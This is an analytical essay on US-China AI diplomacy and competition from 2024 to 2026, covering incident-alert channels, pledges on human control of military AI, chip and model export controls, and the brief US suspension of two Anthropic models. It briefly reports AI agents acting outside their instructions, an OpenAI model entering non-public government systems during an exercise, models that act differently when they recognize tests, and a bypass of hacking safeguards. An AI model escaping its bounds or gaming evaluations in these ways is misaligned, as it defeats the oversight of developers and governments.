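The nuclear promise is specific, since a country that let a machine launch its missiles would contradict it. It required nothing new of the United States, which had said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to say the same, and China does not seem to have done so before Lima. As with the 2015 hacking pledge, any change had to come from China. But China's leaders had probably never wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war, so they conceded little beyond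 being somewhat more willing to discuss their arsenal with Washington.

The promise also allows AI to be used in the steps before a launch. For example, an AI system could analyze radar data and warn a president that missiles will land in twelve minutes. If the president fired back, a human would have made the decision, but would have based it almost entirely on the system's warning.

### Beijing, May 2026

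Donald Trump held his first 2026 meeting with Xi in Beijing in mid-May. Officials touched on AI, but according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account explicitly mentioned technology competition. The leaders mainly agreed on trade and on what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

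The United States and China also planned a Board of Trade to negotiate tariffs on goods that neither side considers sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argued that this left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, saying the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two countries. The summit took place amid tension, and Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed recent American sanctions on Chinese companies and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

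At the May summit, the two leaders published nothing on AI. Four months later, the same leaders, with the same interests in trade, published an agreement on it. Something that changed over the summer probably explains the difference.

### Washington, September 2026

The September agreement began with trade negotiators. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for economic talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they also discussed AI. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) added that they had considered a channel for raising concerns with each other. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China,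 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva under Biden.

Xi arrived in Washington three days later. At the White House, he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026). In the talks that followed, he said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). An American official could reasonably read this remark as a complaint about chip restrictions.

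Each government then published its own list of results. The list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The White House list is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The American wording below comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

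| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

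The White House and Chinese ministry statements use different names for the technology, but their wording is otherwise so close that officials probably worked from a common text. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout. Two months later, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) used both terms, reporting that Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence" and that Xi spoke of the risks of "artificial intelligence".

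This is mostly branding, but it could cause a dispute. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If an ordinary model caused a blackout, an official who did not want to report it could argue that it was not an "SI incident", an excuse the Chinese wording would not allow.

### What an alert would involve

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent had said only that each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

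The two governments could have copied a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. Officers on both sides therefore knew fairly clearly when to call. An equivalent rule for AI might require an alert whenever a model escaped its developer's control and entered a computer system in the other country.

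Even that rule would leave hard cases. EconoTimes describes an incident in June 2026 in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have depended on OpenAI to tell it about the incident, and would then have had to decide whether it was serious enough to report. It is also unclear whether an open-weight Chinese model would still count as one of China's "own" if a criminal in a third country downloaded it and used it to attack an American hospital.

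In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert can reduce this danger, but its value depends heavily on its timing. Suppose China finds an American model in its power grid's computers and considers an accident and an attack equally likely. If the United States then calls to say it was an accident, China learns almost nothing, because an attacker would say the same. Now suppose the call comes before China has noticed anything, and that the United States would make such a call after 60 percent of real accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, since a warning would usually ruin the attack. China could then be about 92 percent confident that it was an accident (0.30 divided by 0.325). The percentages are invented, but the example shows why a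 slow channel may be little better than none.

The AI channel is also useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That incident is a more relevant precedent than the Cold War "red telephone" to which newspapers have compared the channel. The September list includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the ministry put it in a separate paragraph after the eight points and did not connect it to AI.

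### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout records no agreement on AI. Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to communicate more about AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The only new agreement the readout mentions is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

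The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had led the American side of the September talks, told CNBC that there had been an important agreement on AI. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

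Bessent's descriptions of the agreement differed in substance. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". A drone that picks out and destroys a single radar station on its own would break the first rule, but possibly neither of the others. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. An officer who approves two hundred targets in one click is involved in the decision, but can hardly be said to control it.

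| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Use of nuclear weapons | Military decisions, perhaps only major ones |
| Requires | Human "control" | Human involvement |
| Who reported it | Both governments | Bessent |

The Shenzhen agreement would cover much more than the Lima one, but there is much less reason to rely on it. Beijing has not denied Bessent's account. Chinese officials may have thought that Xi's general remark about human control covered the point, or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was. In either case, entrapment would work only against the United States, because a critic could quote Bessent's words but has no matching Chinese statement to quote against China.

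American diplomats were less willing to accept such a rule in writing, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons showed that same month.

It is also unclear whether the new dialogue met in November as planned. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" it. A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention the dialogue or the channel, and by early December neither government appears to have announced that a session took place. The negotiators may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a session. They had done so in New York, and China later described those talks as a dialogue.

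That falls short of what specialists had hoped for. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings Institution discussion in October. Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the November meeting to produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents. Both thought small steps were realistic. Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with incidents that are already public. Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not the right model for now. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

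### Why they agreed in 2026

Recent incidents may explain why the leaders created a channel for AI incidents in September after publishing nothing on AI in May. Over the summer, developers and Britain's testing institute disclosed cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions, some of them against real organizations. This explanation also fits the choice of an incident channel better than any other, because a research exchange would have done just as well if the governments had wanted only a friendly announcement. However, neither government's list names an incident as the reason.

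China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmarks by about 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. A government that is far ahead can hope to manage the worst dangers at home, but once its rival has similar models, it also depends on how the rival handles them. Berkowitz read the September agreement partly as an American acknowledgment that China is a serious competitor. In August, however, Trump had said that the United States was "way ahead of number two", according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

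A narrower gap also makes a race more tempting, so it cannot explain by itself why the two governments chose to talk.

The AI agreement was part of a commercial package. The leaders extended their trade truce and endorsed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, and the White House said that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Both governments therefore had a reason to add results that required little of them, such as a channel with no published rules.

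Trade explains why Bessent and He handled the subject and why they finished in time for the summit, but not why they chose AI. In an interview for *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, called farm trade relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls. If the negotiators had only needed a longer list of agreements, they could have expanded the soybean trade instead.

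**Personal diplomacy.** By November 2026, Trump and Xi had met three times that year and planned a fourth meeting for December. Ng reported that Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. On the same trip they also met Vladimir Putin, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Leaders who enjoy announcing agreements together will look for subjects, and both can say they fear losing control of AI without admitting fault. But the May summit was also friendly, and the leaders published nothing on AI then.

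The incidents probably best explain why the two governments set up the channel, and trade probably best explains the timing. The Geneva talks support this a little. In 2024 there was no comparable series of incidents and no trade package, and the two governments held a day of talks without setting up a channel. With so few cases, though, nobody can separate the causes with much confidence.

The declarations could still have supplied the idea. In Venice two years earlier, the IDAIS scientists had proposed incident reporting, and some of them have access to Chinese leaders. But hotlines between rival powers are much older than the declarations, so officials could have thought of one without the scientists.

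### Bessent's case and Trump's reluctance

Bessent made the fullest American argument for the agreement on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

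Bessent's argument is close to common security. He said that each government is exposed to the other's accidents and mistaken alarms, so each gains when the other handles them well. He did not claim that the two governments trust each other.

Trump had agreed to the channel in September but said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two positions are technically compatible, because a government can keep a channel open without slowing its own AI development. Bessent combined them after Shenzhen, when he told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

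Bessent's and Trump's reasoning would conflict if the dialogue worked. Suppose Chinese and American testers compared methods and found that a new kind of model could evade every safeguard they had. Bessent's reasoning would favor a joint delay, while Trump's would favor one only if he were sure that China would delay too. The governments have not announced any way to check that. Trump seems to value the American lead highly, and in the earlier worked example a valuable lead was enough to stop even the most motivated state.

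It is also harder for rivals to cooperate on testing than to exchange phone numbers. Bucknall and colleagues placed evaluations among the riskier areas for cooperation because the methods can reveal capabilities and secrets. Bessent's plan could avoid much of this risk if officials discussed how to design a test and kept the results to themselves. China's September list mentions neither testing nor release, so it isn't clear that Beijing has agreed to discuss them.

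### Applying the behavior test

None of these acts has been shown to require either government to give anything up. The two governments have offered meetings, a communication channel and assurances that their own generals probably wanted anyway. The Shenzhen rule could put an army at a disadvantage if it ruled out a weapon that works faster without a human, but nobody outside that army could tell whether it had complied. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

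Officials have hardly mentioned the declarations. The eight-point list, Xi's arrival remarks, Xinhua's account of Shenzhen and Bessent's reported remarks do not refer to public goods, the Bletchley Declaration or the scientists' dialogues. Xi had promised "international public goods" in Shanghai in July, when his audience was largely from developing countries, but he apparently did not use the phrase in Washington.

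There are two partial exceptions. In 2024 the White House began the AI passage of its account of the Lima meeting by recalling that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions. Those resolutions gave officials some agreed language to build on. The second exception is Xi's insistence that AI "always remains under human control", which repeats the English wording of China's 2023 initiative. But Xi was restating his own government's position, not responding to pressure from it, and the United States never endorsed the initiative.

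The record is mixed on the third question, whether an act survives a change of government. The Geneva talks ended with Biden's presidency. The idea behind the Lima promise lasted longer, since a Trump official has described a broader version of it, though apparently without mentioning Lima. American military policy had required human control over nuclear weapons under Biden, so the promise could survive without much further support.

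The September agreement is only ten weeks old. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy would. Trump put more faith in personal diplomacy and, according to Ng, told Xi in Shenzhen that no problem would arise while they were both in power. The agreement may face its first test when the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, because the AI talks have gone through the trade negotiators.

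## How the signatories competed over AI

While American and Chinese officials negotiated over incident alerts, their governments were restricting each other's access to AI technology. The United States limited sales of advanced chips, China built up its own chip industry and proposed export controls on its best models, and both kept developing AI for their armed forces. This competition is the strongest evidence that the declarations are only rhetoric, though most of it contradicts only one of their several claims, that AI should be open to every country.

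### American chip controls

A developer needs thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since.

President Joe Biden's administration issued its broadest export rule in January 2025, a week before he left office. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule expanded controls on chips and on model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. It would have given 18 allies and partners nearly unrestricted access to American chips and capped what most other countries could import. Six months earlier, the administration had backed the UN's capacity-building resolution, which was worded loosely enough to allow such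 a rule.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's rule. The same day, it warned that anyone using certain chips from the Chinese company Huawei risked violating American export law, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

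The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, set out the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to American customers, an American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen anyone who used them remotely. A Chinese company could meet these conditions without testing its models for dangerous abilities. BIS justified the change by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority". If officials had seen the controls mainly as a safety measure, they could have asked for safety tests as well as money in return for the chips.

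Researchers cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimated that Chinese buyers could purchase almost a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips the researchers expected China's factories to make that year. But Nvidia had not sold any by 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

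In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where American restrictions were looser. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the customer is an American company. Overseas data centers that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Depending on how officials apply it, this exemption could cover Alibaba, an online retailer that also develops the Qwen models.

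The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a press release from BIS (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks with China, so the same department was restricting China's computing power and planning to exchange testing methods with China. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Cooperation on safety did not earn any country an exemption. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to the network of safety institutes alongside the United States.

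### National strategies

The White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, on 23 July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance in AI and calls on the United States to win it by building data centers quickly, removing regulations, and selling American chips and models to allies while denying the best chips to adversaries. It also recommends research into interpretability and control, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Premier Li Qiang gave his Shanghai speech about AI as an international public good three days later.

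China's leaders also sought an advantage. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips and basic software. In the same speech he said AI could be an international public good, which is compatible with self-reliance if China intends to supply that good itself.

The Chinese government had been paying for self-reliance in chips for years. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund, with about $47 billion. In late 2025 it reportedly told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and in January 2026 Chinese customs officers were reportedly turning H200s away. So China itself probably helped keep Nvidia's sales there at zero. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts predicted that further American pressure would speed up the move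 to domestic chips. They have an interest in saying so, but American companies have made the same argument.

The switch to Chinese chips could also make a safety agreement harder to verify. The scientists at the Venice dialogue suggested building verification mechanisms into AI chips. While China depends on American designs, Washington could require these mechanisms as a condition of sale. Once Chinese developers can train frontier models on Huawei chips, the mechanisms will work only if Beijing agrees to them.

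### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, nearly three years after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing list, 23 of them in AI. It would bar exporters from selling the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents designed for national defense and critical infrastructure. Exporters might also need permission to export models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

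The draft has broad exemptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers restricted models that a company installs overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. A hospital in Kenya that has already downloaded an open Chinese model could keep it, but Moonshot might have to apply for a license before publishing a more capable successor.

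China's commerce ministry gave safety as one of its reasons, saying the measures would prevent "misuse and abuse" and ensure "that AI remains under human control", which is almost the wording of the 2023 initiative. This may be the clearest case of a government using the language of its own declaration to justify restricting its own companies. But the thresholds are poorly suited to improving safety. Size is at best a rough guide to danger, and "world-leading" describes China's position relative to its rivals. The draft also would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model inside China.

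Officials also cited national security, a justification China has long criticized when Americans use it. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. An industry analyst told Chan that the revision looked more like a response to Western restrictions.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). Great-power support has declined with each summit declaration.

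| Summit | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The first two totals come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by researchers at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The last comes from the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) and includes countries that signed after the meeting. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the ministry's list.

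The declaration is not binding, so fear of legal duties probably does not explain why some of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit refused to sign. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). That might explain some of the other refusals, but not China's. The summit also left out an expert commission's recommendation for a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS found the omission unsurprising because no nuclear-armed state had voted for the 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China voted for it, although both had affirmed human control in Lima a year earlier.

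Military programs continued despite the declarations. In August 2023, six months after the Hague summit, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. In January 2026, a few weeks before the Spanish summit, the Pentagon issued a strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first". China's military has worked towards what it calls "intelligentized" warfare since at least 2019, and displayed a range of uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

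None of this broke the 2023 declaration, because governments had promised only to use military AI responsibly and had not ruled out any weapon. Both powers' refusal to sign in 2026 is more telling, because they had accepted similar language in 2023 and neither text required anything of them.

### Which acts contradict which claims

| Act | What it contradicts | What it can coexist with |
|---|---|---|
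| American chip controls | AI should be open to all countries | AI safety is a global public good |
| China's draft export controls | AI should be open to all countries | AI must remain under human control |
| A national strategy to win the race | Common security | The risks of AI cross borders |
| Keeping safety tests secret | Safety knowledge should be a public good | The risks of AI cross borders |
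| Refusing the 2026 military text | The support both powers gave in 2023 | The legal duties of both powers |

The contradiction over openness is most embarrassing for China, which has promised far more often than the United States to share AI. China's exemptions reduce the contradiction, since most foreign users would keep their access. American officials have mostly promised to sell AI to friendly countries, which is consistent with chip controls.

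Chip controls are compatible with the claim that safety is a public good. A country can give away a method for blocking requests about nerve agents and still refuse to sell the hardware for training models. Some people defend the controls as a way of supplying safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that withholding chips from autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. His company also gains when foreign competitors have fewer chips, though that does not refute his argument.

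If the leading country is 12 months ahead and needs 4 months to make a new model safe, it can take the 4 months and still lead by 8. If it is only 3 months ahead, it would fall behind by taking that time. A longer lead therefore gives it more time for safety work before it loses first place, and chip controls may lengthen the lead. The controls also reduce the number of countries that can build a dangerous model, which helps where safety depends on the least careful developer.

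The argument works only if the leader uses the lead for safety work. A government that values the lead for its own sake will keep all 12 months. The controls also give the rival a reason to hurry and to distrust any offer of joint restraint, the reaction that Palme's commission warned about in the nuclear arms race. The H200 decision suggests that American officials were willing to give up part of the buffer for revenue.

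Secrecy contradicts the public-good claim more directly. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Trump's June order, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with other governments.

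### Whether any government held back

If leaders believed that everyone shares the danger, they might at some point have delayed, limited or given up a frontier capability and cited that danger as the reason. American companies' decisions reveal little about what their government believes. This applies both to their spending on data centers and to Anthropic's choice, made on its own initiative, to withhold Claude Mythos from the public in early 2026.

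On 12 June 2026, the United States issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to switch them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government cited national security without giving details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, but said the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

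Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected partners. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers that officials had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

These restrictions pass the first question of the behavior test because they required a sacrifice. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, briefly lost the use of its best products, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The administration imposed the restrictions even though it talked constantly about winning the AI race.

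But officials did not give shared risk as their reason. A Commerce spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026) said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the directive, he referred to "diversion risks", the term officials use for chips that end up in the wrong country, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The directive also sorted users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital could not. Officials may have chosen export law because it was the quickest power they had. Even so, a government worried about a danger to everyone would have had reason to warn its allies, and no such warning is publicly known.

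There is less evidence of restraint by other governments. China's draft controls cite human control but have not yet held back a model. In the Lima statement, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country is known to have wanted to give AI that control. Britain has tested frontier models but has never stopped one from being released.

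The American government may now be able to delay models more routinely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a framework completed in August is voluntary in name only, because companies saw in June what could happen if they refused. The center opposes the administration on most issues, but OpenAI's compliance supports this argument. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's testers could lose the early access they use to find dangers before a release.
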